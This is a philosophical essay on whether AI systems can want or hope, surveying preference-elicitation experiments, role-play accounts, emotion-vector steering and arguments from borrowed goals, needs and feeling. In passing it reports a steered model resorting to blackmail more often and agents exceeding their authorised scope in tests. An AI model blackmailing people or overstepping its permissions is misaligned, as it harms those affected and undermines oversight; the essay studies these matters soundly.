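Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, defines wanting by behavior. In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, he says that a system wants an outcome "in the behaviorist sense" if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles, whatever goes on inside it. Nobody would say that a blender wants to blend apples, but we might start to if somebody filled it with oranges and it spat them out, crawled to the pantry, loaded itself with apples and plugged itself in.

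Soares argues that skill at long tasks and wanting in this sense are more or less the same thing. A long project in the real world involves repeated surprises. A system that turned to something else after each one would rarely finish, so one that does finish must keep returning to its target.

He adds that the target need not be the one the system's designers trained it to pursue. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, but people came to want good meals and friends who admire them, and they invented birth control to limit how many children they have.

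In the discussion below the post, Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, objected that Soares conflates two kinds of wanting. Someone can repeatedly ask a language model which action would best achieve some outcome and carry out its answers, and the whole arrangement will steer towards that outcome, overcoming one obstacle after another. But the same model will help just as readily with a different outcome if the user asks about that one instead. Its users can therefore control what it pursues by changing the prompt, whereas the usual arguments about dangerous AI concern goals that people cannot easily control or test for. Another participant replied that wanting comes in degrees, and that both training and the software around a model can give a system more of it.

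Soares wrote when AI systems were still poor at long tasks and, as he saw it, showed little sign of wanting anything. The best agents can now often complete software tasks that take a skilled person many hours. They could hardly do this without recovering from errors and returning to the task, so his first claim holds up fairly well. But he says the claim is almost a tautology. If wanting just means reliably reaching a target despite obstacles, then success at long tasks full of obstacles is a form of wanting, but it doesn't show whether the agent sees the outcome as good or would count as having a genuine desire.

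His claim about unintended targets doesn't follow from success at long tasks either. An agent that spends 12 hours fixing a program may be pursuing only the goal in its instructions, and may pursue the opposite goal if they change. To find out whether it has aims of its own, researchers have to vary the instructions, or leave the choice open, and see what it keeps choosing.

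## Evidence of preferences in present AI systems

An experimenter can test what a language model prefers by giving it a choice. A single choice is weak evidence, because the model has to write something even if it has no preference. Researchers therefore ask thousands of questions and check whether the answers are consistent.

### From paired choices to a scale

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested the preferences of 23 language models over 500 outcomes, which ranged from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid strike that devastates the Earth. Each question asked which of two outcomes the model would prefer, and the model could answer only "A" or "B". They usually asked each question ten times and also swapped the order of the outcomes, so each pair produced a percentage rather than a single answer.

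They then looked for numbers, called utilities, that would reproduce those percentages. Each outcome x gets an average utility, μ(x), and a variance, σ²(x), which allows for wavering. The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns 0 into 50%, 1 into 84% and 2 into 98%. Suppose a fall in global poverty has an average utility of 1, a kayak has 0, and both have a variance of 0.5. The fraction is then 1, so the model should choose the fall in poverty 84% of the time.

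To measure consistency, Mazeika and colleagues checked how often a model's choices went in a circle, as when it prefers a kayak to a horse, a horse to $10, and $10 to a kayak. Choosing by coin toss would produce a circle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models produced one in less than 1%. They also found that the fitted utilities predicted larger models' choices better than smaller models' choices. Asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

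The utilities can also reveal rankings that a model's answers to direct questions would contradict. Mazeika and colleagues found how many lives in different countries had the same utility for GPT-4o, and calculated that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life.

These results show that the models don't choose at random, but any fixed rule produces consistent choices. If a program always picked the outcome whose description came first in the alphabet, its choices would never be circular and utilities would fit them perfectly, yet nobody would say it preferred those outcomes. Consistency shows that a model has some stable way of choosing, and the next step is to find out what that is.

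### When the format changes the answer

If a model's choices depend only on the outcomes being compared, they should stay the same when the presentation changes. Mazeika and colleagues tested this mainly on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, reworded the question and replaced "A" and "B" with other labels. The utilities estimated from the new answers correlated strongly with the originals.

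The order of the options caused more trouble. When GPT-4o had no clear favourite, it often answered "A" whichever outcome was listed there, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". Mazeika and colleagues argue that a model answers this way when it is indifferent but isn't allowed to answer "neither". Averaging over both orders turns such answers into a 50–50 split, and they found that utilities then fit many models' choices much better.

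But averaging gives the same result, 50%, for a model that weighs two options and finds them equal and for a model that answers by position without weighing anything. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) reports that a Claude Opus model came out almost exactly even on eight questions of taste, such as choosing a café name or a melody, and the results could not show which kind of model it was.

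Other studies found larger effects. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) tested 30 models on choices between short-term and long-term options. With time horizons of one to five years, several families of models often changed their answers when the options swapped places. The study concludes that such a model is "responding to surface form" and has not expressed a preference. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), changing the labels or order of the options affected the measured values more than rewording the question did. Wording can matter too. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) reports that when asked which of two names or cities it would "put first", the model overwhelmingly chose the one that came first in the alphabet.

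The language of a question also affects which option a model chooses. In *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, eight models answered 18 dilemmas in two languages. Between languages, the probability of choosing a given option changed by about 0.20 on average, and each model reversed between two and six of its answers. But some comparisons between models were the same in both languages, including which Anthropic model had the least extreme preferences. This suggests that such tests are better for comparing models under the same conditions than for showing what any one model values.

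Requiring models to choose may itself create some of the preferences. *Mind the Gap* (2026) allowed 24 models to answer that they had no preference or that it depended. When stating their preferences, the models gave one of these neutral answers between 48.2% and 100% of the time. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) re-examined the ranking of lives in *Randomness, Not Representation*. GPT-4o valued lives in different countries equally when it could give a neutral answer, and the ranking appeared only when it could not.

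A neutral answer doesn't prove indifference either, because posttraining may teach a model to say that all lives are equal. The ranking might be a real tendency that the neutral answer hides, or a slight leaning that affects nothing unless somebody forces a choice. To find out which, researchers have to look at what models do when nobody is asking them to rank anything.

### Points, pain and pleasure

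An early attempt to go beyond rankings used a method from research on animals. An animal that will put up with more cold to reach tastier food, but only up to a point, seems to be weighing the cold against the food. Biologists treat this as inconclusive evidence that the animal feels pleasure and pain.

*Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (Keeling, Street and colleagues, 2024) tested nine language models with a game. Each model was told to get as many points as possible by choosing 1, 2 or 3, and received the number of points it chose. When the game involved no pain or pleasure, every model chose 3 every time. In one version, the models were told that choosing 3 would also bring "a momentary feeling of pain", with an intensity ranging from 1 to 10 or from "extremely mild" to "excruciating". In the other, they were told that choosing 2 would bring pleasure.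 The experimenters ran each version 50 times at each intensity.

Four of the nine models switched from mostly taking the points to mostly avoiding pain or seeking pleasure once the stated intensity was high enough. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was especially sensitive to the numerical pain scale, where each extra step multiplied its odds of taking the three points by 0.06. Odds of 10 to 1 (a 91% chance) would fall to 0.6 to 1 (38%) after one more step. It never gave up points for pleasure in this way. Command R+ was the only model to make trade-offs in all four conditions but, oddly, it avoided "extremely intense" pain and went back to taking the points when the pain was "excruciating".

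Gemini 1.5 Pro avoided pain at every level, even the mildest. Keeling and colleagues suggest this may be due to training for harmlessness. Claude 3 Opus refused to play any of the 50 games that offered "extremely intense" pleasure. It mentioned addictive substances in some of its refusals in the pleasure games.

The experimenters told the models in writing that they would receive pain, but inflicted none. Keeling and colleagues describe two possible explanations for the trade-offs. A model may represent how strongly pain motivates people and use this to imitate a human choice, without being motivated itself. Or the model's representation of pain may actually motivate it. This would still leave open whether the model feels anything, and Keeling and colleagues do not present the game as a test of that. The choices in the game fit both accounts. They hoped that looking inside the models would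 help to decide between the explanations, and later researchers have begun to do this.

### Working for a preferred outcome

People who prefer one outcome to another usually act to get it. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether language models do the same. They first repeated the fitting procedure with seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 mini, on outcomes involving religions, animals, countries and policies. The utilities predicted 94.4% of choices not used to fit them, so the models' rankings were highly consistent.

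Then they asked each model to write essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese. They presented each task as a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. Each model did the same task twice, once for an outcome from the top third of its ranking and once for an outcome from the bottom third. Three other language models judged which piece was better, without seeing the outcomes.

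The piece written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%). Larger differences in utility didn't raise the win rate. The prospect of saving 1,000 human lives produced no better work than a competition with nothing at stake.

The models were able to do better, and the judges were able to tell good work from bad, so this result needs another explanation. When Zhou and Ackerman added an instruction to try hard, the resulting piece won 76.8% of the time. A model told that it was "world-class" also beat the same model told that it was "skilled" in 61.2% of comparisons.

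When the imaginary sponsor would fund something harmful, the models' work got worse and won only 40.5% of comparisons with work from a competition without a sponsor. The consequences of winning could therefore affect the writing, which counts against the possibility that the models did not treat the sponsor as real. Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that posttraining had probably taught models to avoid, so an aversion to harm may affect a model's work even though its ranking of countries or animals doesn't. They did not test the most advanced models, and they measured only the quality of writing.

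Evidence from other kinds of behaviour is more mixed. Zhou and Ackerman describe a 2026 study by Katarina Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. Giving advice about a donation is close to stating a preference, so their agreement is less surprising. *Value Leakage* (2026) provides better evidence that a preference can affect work. In a task that led to a donation, how long models persisted depended on who would receive the money. This is compatible with Zhou and Ackerman's result, since a preference might affect whether an agent keeps going without improving a single piece of writing.

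Preferences can also differ from one set of choices to another. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compared standard questionnaires with strategic games in which the models received no instructions about what to value. Every model seemed to care a lot about the environment in the questionnaires but gave it much less weight in the games. The models also gave less weight to their partner's payoff in the games.

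### Choosing tasks

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it published a technical report, called a system card, that included an assessment of the model's possible welfare. In one test of its preferences, the model chose between pairs of tasks, and it tended to choose creative and helpful tasks and to avoid harmful ones. Anthropic has continued to publish welfare assessments with later models.

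The aversion to harmful tasks is hard to interpret, because Anthropic trains its models to refuse them. A preference that comes from training can still be real, since people acquire many of theirs from their upbringing. But a model that had learned only to choose harmless options in a questionnaire would give the same answers. The preference is more credible if it also shows in the model's other behaviour.

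*Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) compared what models said they preferred with what they chose when moving around a virtual environment. The stated preferences and the choices generally agreed. In a second experiment, changing how questions were presented usually changed the models' answers, though some patterns persisted. The agreement in the first experiment is encouraging, but one would also expect it from a model that keeps up a consistent character.

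### Playing a character

Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds propose in *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023) thinking of a chatbot as playing a character. They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A language model that says it has thought of an object may be playing the part of someone who has, without having settled on one as a person usually would. If someone regenerates its final answer several times, it may name a different object each time, all of them consistent with its earlier replies.

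On this account, a model that says it prefers poetry to spreadsheets is saying what its character would say. Mazeika and colleagues' own experiments show that playing a character could produce very orderly preferences. They told a language model that it was a particular politician and fitted utilities to its answers. The utilities for the model as Bernie Sanders and as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, while those for it as Sanders and as Donald Trump had a correlation of 0.13. The utilities differed in sensible ways even though the model did not hold all these politicians' views. A good fit is therefore not enough to tell whether the model holds a preference or is only playing somebody who does.

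A model's choices may change when it is given a new role even if its preferences don't, just as an actor who loves poetry can play an accountant who hates it. Behaviour that the role doesn't cover is better evidence. If the actor kept learning verses in his breaks, we would conclude that he loved poetry. Suppose a model that usually chooses poetry plays the accountant and is given a long, dull task, which funds a poetry prize in some trials and a spreadsheet course in others. If it persists longer for the poetry prize under many wordings, it probably prefers poetry. If it persists longer for the spreadsheet course, it is probably playing the role. Researchers could strengthen the result by finding an internal state that seems to drive both the model's choices and its persistence, then changing it to see whether both change.

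No experiment described here has shown all this for a single preference. The aversion to harm comes closest, because it affects both what models choose and how well they write. But Zhou and Ackerman did not vary the role the model played in those tests, so the aversion might still belong to the helpful assistant that models are trained to play in posttraining.

The distinction between a model's own preferences and those of a character it plays is less sharp than it appears. If posttraining made one character so stable that no prompt could remove it, and its preferences guided everything the model did, there would be little point in saying that the model was only playing a part. An actor who never left his part, even when alone, would be hard to distinguish from the character. Present models do not have such a stable character, as their changing answers show.

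### Emotion-like states inside the network

Some of the strongest evidence that models have states resembling motives comes from experiments that alter their internal activity. In 2026 Anthropic reported 171 "emotion vectors", patterns in a large language model's internal activity that each correspond to an emotion. According to *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026), strengthening the "desperate" pattern increased how often the model resorted to blackmail from 22% to 72%, while strengthening the "calm" pattern reduced the rate to zero.

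The pattern for "desperate" thus helps the model write about desperation and also changes what the model does, in roughly the direction that desperation might push a person. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* found similar patterns in nine much smaller models. Strengthening these patterns changed behaviour at every size tested, from 124 million to 3 billion weights, although they were organised differently from those in the most advanced models.

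Steering can also damage a model's output. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) describes steering a model's activity towards joy or anger. Three people who did not know which text was which agreed that the tone had changed as intended. The joyful text was still fluent, but the angry text broke down into garbled profanity. When steering pushes a model this far from its normal activity, the output may be little evidence of what the state does in ordinary use.

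These states are different from goals. Desperation makes a person more willing to take drastic steps, but it doesn't determine what she is trying to achieve. Mazeika and colleagues studied something closer to a goal. They trained probes to predict an outcome's utility from a model's internal activity. The probes did well on larger models, but the researchers did not follow up with an intervention, so this evidence is only correlational.

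The interventions also fit the role-play account. A novelist who imagined her hero as more desperate would write a more desperate plot, and strengthening the "desperate" state might change the model's picture of its character in the same way. Experimenters could investigate this by having the model write a story about two people, one calm and one desperate. If the state only represents characters, they should be able to change one person's emotion without affecting the other person or the model's work on an unrelated task. If the state affects everything the model does, whoever the text is about, it is more like a mood of the model's own.

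### When a motive explains something

In 2026, AI agents went beyond their authorised scope to pursue the goals set in tests, and investigators described the agents in terms of motivation. Such a description can explain behaviour or merely rename it.

In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung follows Dennett and grants a system goals, in a minimal sense, if ascribing them helps people predict, understand or control its behaviour. Suppose a delivery robot cuts across a private yard. If we say it was motivated to arrive sooner, we can predict that it will stay on the road when the road is faster, and that it will look for another short cut when the gate is locked. Saying that it was motivated to cut across yards adds nothing. A pocket calculator fails this test, because saying that it wants to get its sums right doesn't help anyone predict what it will do.

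Investigators can test a proposed motive by changing the agent's situation. If an agent exceeded its scope to get a piece of information, it should stay within scope when it has that information from the start, and try other routes when investigators block the first. If it exceeds its scope even when it already has the information, the proposed motive was wrong or was only a label for the behaviour. The agent's written reasoning may suggest which motive to test, but it is weak evidence on its own because it often omits what influenced the agent.

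Even a motive that passes this test may amount to less than it would in a person. Dung counts habits as goal-directed only in the minimal sense, and an agent might have learned a habit of looking around computer systems during training because doing so is often useful. Saying that it "wanted the information" would still predict its behaviour fairly well. As with the rats and their lever, investigators could test for a habit by making the information worthless halfway through the task and seeing whether the agent keeps looking for it.

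## Arguments that no machine can want anything

The experiments in the previous section would not persuade someone who thinks machines are the wrong sort of thing to want anything. On this view, however consistent a machine's choices were and however hard it worked, it would only be imitating desire, and better tests would just measure the imitation more precisely.

In O'Reilly's *AI's desire*, the writer can easily imagine a computer that invites passers-by to play Go, since an engineer would only have to connect a Go program to a camera and a speaker. But he can't imagine the computer wanting to play. He thinks this is because he has seen inside such machines and knows that people made them. He ends by asking whether this is a limit on what people can build or only on his own imagination.

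Being unable to imagine a machine wanting something doesn't prove much, because a neuroscientist tracing signals through a brain doesn't see any wanting there either. Critics need an argument, and the four main ones differ in how much they would exclude. An argument might apply to everything people could ever build, including a living cell assembled in a laboratory, or to every digital computer, or only to the systems that exist so far.

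### Borrowed goals

The delivery robot aims at quick deliveries because a company wants its parcels to arrive. According to the first argument, all machines are like this:

1. To want something, a system must have a goal of its own.
2. A goal that somebody else gave the system is not its own.
3. Designers, trainers or users gave every machine all of its goals.
4. So no machine wants anything.

The usual reply is that people didn't choose their basic goals either. Evolution gave us hunger, and our parents and teachers gave us many of our interests. Upbringing is the better comparison, because parents and teachers have purposes of their own, as the company does, while evolution has none. Cappelen and Dever point out that the interests parents instil in their children are still the children's interests. If a father teaches his daughter to love chess because he loves it, she really does love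 chess, so the second premise is false.

The third is doubtful too, since machines can learn goals. The delivery robot learned for itself to collect a toll pass. The pass could be seen as only a means to the company's end, but Byrnes and Soares both argue that training can also give a system ultimate goals that its designers never chose. Cappelen and Dever add that a user can show ChatGPT a chess position and let it decide whether to play to win or to lose. ChatGPT makes this choice only because somebody asked it to, but they reply that people rarely acquire an interest because they already wanted to have it.

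Perhaps the real worry is about who controls the machine now, rather than where its goals came from. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's marionette example separates these questions, because it tests only whether somebody else's thoughts about a movement explain that movement. They think companies fail this test. If Microsoft sues Google, a lawyer has to file the papers, and the explanation of the lawsuit depends on what she believes about Microsoft's action. They conclude that saying Microsoft wants things is only a useful fiction.

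A robot steered by a remote driver clearly isn't acting on beliefs of its own. Neither is a robot whose whole program is "take the bridge road", because its programmer had that exact turn in mind. But when a robot that compares roads detects a queue and turns towards the valley, nobody else had any beliefs about that turn. The engineers' beliefs explain why the robot has a map and a goal, but not why it turned.

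The test needs a small correction, because a ballet dancer raises her arm when the choreographer wants it raised, yet she has desires. Unlike a marionette, she has her own reasons for following the choreographer, and nobody choreographs the rest of her life. It is better to ask whether somebody else's thoughts explain everything a system does than to disqualify it because of particular movements.

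In another version of the argument, a machine's goals have only borrowed meaning. John Searle, whom Cappelen and Dever quote, distinguishes a thirsty person from a dry lawn, which we call thirsty only as a figure of speech, and from a French sentence about thirst, which has its meaning only because French speakers use it that way. A critic might say that the words "parcel delivered" in the robot's list of goals are like the French sentence. But people borrow meanings too. In Cappelen and Dever's example, a woman can think that quarks come in three colours only because she has learned some of the language of physics, but the thought is still hers.

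Another problem, which Goldstein and Levinstein raise, is that language agents get their goals from prompts and don't keep them for long. Somebody who wants a window open for five minutes still has a desire. But people also have lasting desires that can overrule the brief ones, and an agent that keeps nothing between sessions may have no lasting desires. This matters if, as Butlin thinks, genuine desires have to fit together. The problem comes from how people currently build and use agents, and they could instead let an agent run for years and revise its goals.

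The argument from borrowed goals therefore rules out desires in remote-controlled machines and very simple programs, and raises doubt about whether many current agents have them. It gives no reason to think digital computers in general can't want things.

### Nothing matters to it

A machine that controlled its own movements might still not care how things turned out. The philosopher John Haugeland wrote in *Understanding Natural Language* (1979) that "the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't give a damn" (quoted in Topos Institute slides, 2025). According to Lancaster University's lecture notes *The Prospects for AI*, he meant that computers have no sense of self, and so no sense that an experience has made them greater or smaller. Some stories make sense only to somebody who knows what guilt, shame or embarrassment is like, and a translator who didn't see why an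 event was embarrassing would translate the story badly.

Applied to wanting, the argument is:

1. To want something is to care whether it happens.
2. Only a being with a sense of itself, which events can diminish or enlarge, can care about anything.
3. No computer has such a sense of itself.
4. So no computer wants anything.

The best reply is that the second premise is too strong. A mouse wants cheese, though it probably can't feel embarrassed. Haugeland was explaining why computers don't understand language, and he may have been right that understanding people's stories takes a sense of self. *Haugeland's understanding* (2025) defends a similar view, that understanding depends on care and the capacity to take responsibility. But a mouse can want cheese without understanding stories.

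A weaker kind of caring would be enough for the mouse. An outcome matters to an animal in this sense if it affects what the animal notices, how hard it tries and whether it tries again after failing. Some machines meet part of this description. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini mention that T. M. Scanlon and Neil Sinhababu both say desire helps direct attention, and that the agents in Smallville consider their goals when deciding whether to attend to a new observation. The evidence about effort is less favourable, since the models that Zhou and Ackerman tested wrote no better when a cause they ranked highly would benefit.

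The abstract of a talk, *Does anything matter to an LLM?*, extends the argument from wanting to meaning. A theory of meaning needs a difference between success and failure, so if nothing can be a success or a failure for a language model, its words don't mean anything either. This is a useful warning to anyone who accepts that models have beliefs but denies that anything matters to them. But someone already convinced that a model means what it writes could use the same argument in reverse to conclude that some things do matter to it.

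Cappelen and Dever discuss the related objection that nothing changes for a model when it fails. They answer that ChatGPT can recognise an unhelpful reply and apologise for it, and that a person's projects can succeed or fail after her death, when nothing can change for her. Neither answer is very strong, because posttraining could teach a model to apologise whether or not it cared, and the dead person did care about her projects while she was alive. A system that noticed its own failures without being told and acted on them would be better evidence. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, observe that language models can often find their errors when asked, but don't otherwise realise that they have made any. This is less true of the agents that now work for hours on a program, since they have to notice failed tests and try something else.

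An essay in Epoché Magazine (2023) uses Haugeland's work to argue that computers might eventually give a damn if their makers gave them a greater sensitivity to time, finitude and a complex world. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has proposed giving AI "maternal instincts", so that it would relate to people as a mother does to her child. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) tries to give a network such a learned disposition, one that its own reward cannot later undo, and calls the result "instinct-like only in function". A network like this would care in the mouse's sense at most. Haugeland's argument is a fair criticism of many systems built so far, but it doesn't show that a computer could never care about anything.

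### Only living things have needs

Perhaps nothing matters to a computer because it doesn't have to do anything to go on existing. Hans Jonas made this contrast central to *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966). A stone lasts if nothing disturbs it, but an organism has to keep replacing its own material, and it dies if it stops. It therefore has needs, and things can be good or bad for it. The argument about machines is:

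1. Wanting grows out of the needs of a being that has to keep itself going.
2. Only a being that produces and maintains itself by its own activity has such needs.
3. No machine produces and maintains itself.
4. So no machine wants anything.

Barandiaran and Almendros defend a modern version based on the enactive approach, which explains minds by the way living things act to sustain themselves. They set three conditions for agency, rather than for desire. The system must produce and sustain itself as something distinct from its surroundings (individuality). Its goals must come from what it needs to keep existing (normativity). And the system itself must be the source of what it does (interactional asymmetry). When a nurse moves a patient, for example, the movement isn't the patient's action, even if it is good for him.

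Their example of a system that meets all three conditions is a bacterium swimming towards sugar. Its metabolism makes the membrane that separates it from the water, along with the chemical machinery inside. Because it is made this way, sugar is good for it and some other chemicals are bad, whatever anyone thinks. It changes how it swims so that it reaches more sugar.

A language model doesn't make or repair itself, and people have to keep its hardware running. Its goals come from a loss function, the measure of error that engineers chose for its training. Nothing happens to the model if it answers badly. Barandiaran and Almendros allow that it partly meets the third condition when it works inside an agent, because what it has already written shapes what it does next.

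A bacterium that goes without food for long enough falls apart. The delivery robot also has to recharge, but if its battery runs out, it just stops, and somebody can plug it in a month later.

This argument may well be right about how wanting began, but it doesn't follow that everything that wants must have needs now. Flight began in animals, yet aeroplanes fly without being descended from them. The Greek gods could not die, yet their stories make sense only if they wanted things very much. People also want things that work against their survival. For example, a hunger striker refuses the food she needs because she wants a prisoner released.

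Barandiaran and Almendros can explain the hunger striker because they don't think all our goals come from metabolism. They think a person is also a network of habits that sustain one another, and that she acts to preserve the identity they form. A philosopher, for example, struggles to get a sentence right because he sees himself as a philosopher. The hunger striker might be preserving her identity even though this harms her body. But if a pattern of habits can be what an agent acts to preserve, it is less clear why software couldn't have one. A software agent that ran for years might have habits that would fade unless it kept acting on them. Barandiaran and Almendros write that new forms of digital agency may yet appear, although they think this would depend on how a system was organised and not just on its size.

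Man and Damasio (2019), in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, try to answer the argument with a design for a machine that has something at stake. They say that defining intelligence as the ability to achieve goals leaves out whose goals they are. In their view, an intelligent agent should have an overall goal of preserving itself, as organisms do through homeostasis, the regulation that keeps the body in a condition in which it can live. In creatures with minds, feelings express how this regulation is going and help guide behaviour. Man and Damasio propose robots built from soft materials that regulate themselves in a similar way. They suggest such machines might acquire a source of motivation and an equivalent of feeling, and might also work better in a range of environments.

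The proposal is based on most of the argument, including the idea that motivation should come from having something to preserve, and is meant to make the third premise false. If it worked, the argument would no longer apply to all machines, but it would still apply to a chatbot running in a data centre.

It might not fully succeed on enactive terms either. A soft robot could protect its skin from tears without having made the skin, so it would have something to lose but would not produce itself as a bacterium does. If its designers gave it the rule "keep the battery above 20%", a critic would call this another borrowed goal. Vulnerability can also be mistaken for desire. A laptop that erased its memory whenever its battery ran out would have more to lose than an ordinary laptop, but it wouldn't want to be plugged in. For that, something inside it would also have to aim at keeping the battery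 charged.

Even if every premise about present machines is true, this argument doesn't exclude all possible machines. A cell that chemists built from scratch would be a machine in the broad sense and would have needs like any other cell. The argument comes closest to excluding digital computers, because the hardware lasts or wears out in much the same way whatever program it runs. But a computer that controlled a self-maintaining body could be part of something with needs, much as a brain is.

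### Desire must be felt

Man and Damasio connect having needs with having feelings, and many people think feelings are what machines really lack. Cappelen and Dever set out the argument for language models, and it extends easily to machines in general:

1. To desire something is to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to have happened and displeasure when it seems not to have.
2. Machines cannot feel pleasure or displeasure.
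3. So machines have no desires.

The first premise is the hedonic theory of desire. An obvious objection is that people have desires they aren't feeling. A mother wants her son to pass his exams even while she is asleep. A man may arrange to work from home for years before he realises that he has been wanting to avoid his colleagues. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote Schroeder's summary of the standard theory, on which "a desire is a desire whether it is part of consciousness or not".

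These cases show that a desire doesn't always have to be conscious, but they don't refute the hedonic theory, which requires only a disposition to feel. The mother would be pleased if she woke up to good news. The man would probably be relieved if his office closed, even if he didn't know why. To refute the theory, we need a desire without that disposition. Cappelen and Dever suggest Dever's own desire to run another 50-kilometre race, since he takes no pleasure when it seems to him that he has done so. A defender could reply that he must feel at least a little satisfaction, or that he wants something else the race would bring. But it is hard to see why he would have to feel anything to count as wanting to run.

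The defender could instead make the weaker claim that only a being capable of some feeling can have desires, even if not every desire involves one. Dever's race is no objection to this claim, because he has plenty of other feelings. But it is then hard to explain what those other feelings contribute. In a thought experiment about wellbeing, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini imagine a being that behaves exactly like a person but experiences nothing, and then give it one unchanging experience of a plain white field. They think this would make no difference to whether its life could go well. It seems just as odd to say that the experience would turn its merely apparent desires into real ones. If the defender adds that the feeling must be connected with the thing desired, the claim becomes the hedonic theory again, and Dever's race is an objection to it.

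The defender might answer that the being didn't want anything before or after, because it never had the right kind of experience. People's intuitions about such a being differ, so the thought experiment can't settle the matter. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also point out that if advanced aliens arrived, we could plausibly find out that they had beliefs and desires while being unsure whether they were conscious. This suggests our ordinary idea of desire doesn't include feeling.

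Cappelen and Dever offer two more replies. One treats pleasure and displeasure simply as states that motivate, so a machine could have them without feeling anything. This saves the first premise by changing what it means. The other accepts that desire requires feeling and reverses the argument: since language models have desires, they must have feelings too. This works only if there is already good evidence that models have desires of the kind that requires feeling. The evidence so far, from choices and behaviour, is at best evidence of desires that don't require it.

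If pleasure and pain require phenomenal consciousness and machines don't have it, a machine could still want things in the sense that explains behaviour. It could have a state that directed its attention, guided its plans, competed with its other goals and lasted until the machine reached its target or had reason to give up. But it could not enjoy succeeding or suffer from failing. That would be a large difference from people and animals, and on some views it would mean that nothing was good or bad for the machine. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini disagree, because on theories that define wellbeing as getting what one wants, satisfying a desire counts even if nobody feels satisfied.

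Which machines the argument excludes depends on what consciousness requires. On one theory, a state is conscious when it is available to many systems in the mind, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think the memory of the Smallville agents may already meet this condition. If it does, the second premise might be false of some present systems. If consciousness depends on living tissue, the argument excludes all digital computers but not a machine grown from cells. The argument would exclude every machine only if consciousness required something that no maker could supply, such as a soul. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini don't believe that people have souls, but they add that if people did, AI systems might have them too.

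## What hoping adds to wanting

Even someone who accepts that a machine can want things may hesitate to say that it hopes. Suppose the delivery robot has just set off along the bridge road. It estimates an 80% chance that the bridge is open, and it ranks a 10-minute trip above a 30-minute one. Whether it hopes that the bridge is open depends on what hope requires besides a desire and an estimate.

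### Wanting what may or may not happen

Most recent discussions of hope start from an account that adds only one condition to wanting, which concerns how likely the outcome is. R. S. Downie wrote in 1963 that a person hopes for something if she desires it and it falls within a range of physical possibility that "includes the improbable but excludes the certain". J. P. Day wrote in 1969 that someone hopes for an outcome if he wishes for it and thinks it has some probability, "however small". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hope* (2017) quotes both and calls this the standard account.

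Hope, unlike optimism, requires no minimum probability, so a patient can hope for a miraculous cure she doesn't expect. But certainty excludes hope. Pettit (2004), in *Hope and Its Place in Mind*, points out that he can't hope his team wins while he watches a replay of a match he knows they won. The outcome can also be in the past. Bovens (2021), in *Hope*, says that a soldier may hope that a comrade who died behind enemy lines was not tortured first.

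On this account, the robot hopes for an open bridge, if it wants and believes anything at all, because an open bridge would serve its goal and it treats one as likely but not certain. It would still hope if floods closed the valley road and the chance of an open bridge fell to 5%. On a morning when a queue sends it to the valley, it has no reason to hope the bridge is open, because the trip takes 16 minutes whether the bridge is open or closed. A thermostat never hopes, even if it wants a warm room, because it has no state that represents how likely the room is to warm up.

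This would show that machines can hope only if the standard account were right, and human cases suggest that the account requires too little. Bovens imagines a fan of the singer Lana Del Rey who would love to see her perform nearby and knows that it might happen, but hardly ever thinks about it. He denies that the fan is hoping for a concert. Pettit accepts the standard account as a "lowest common denominator" that covers hopes for anything from apple pie for dinner to life after death, but he thinks that our most important hopes involve more. If he is right, the robot's hope for an open bridge is at most the minimal kind that someone might have for apple pie.

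### The lottery ticket

The best-known objection to the standard account comes from Ariel Meirav's *The nature of hope* (2009). A man comes home with a lottery ticket, full of hope. His wife wants the money as much as he does, and they agree that the chance of winning is one in a hundred thousand, but she isn't hopeful at all. Both meet the account's conditions, so the account must leave out whatever makes the difference between them. Similarly, one patient may hope for a cure while another, with the same desire and the same estimate of the chances, despairs of it.

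Suppose two copies of the robot have the same goal, the same travel times and the same 80%. Nothing in the standard account could make one hopeful and the other despairing. If hope can differ between the husband and his wife, it has to come from another part of the program. Philosophers have proposed several candidates for that part, and we can ask whether a machine could have each one.

Bovens proposes that hoping adds imagination to wanting. To hope for the concert, the fan would have to spend some time picturing it, including the songs and who would go with her. A machine would need to simulate the outcome it wants and keep coming back to it. MuZero's search does part of this when it keeps returning to promising lines of play, but it does so to choose a move, whereas the fan has nothing to choose. *Hope as an Intellectual and Civic Virtue of the Imagination* (2023) adds that the hoper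 represents herself as living through the outcome or watching it. MuZero's training doesn't require it to represent itself. A language agent could write a scene in which it hosts a successful party, but the scene would be poor evidence of hope if the agent wrote it only because a prompt asked for one.

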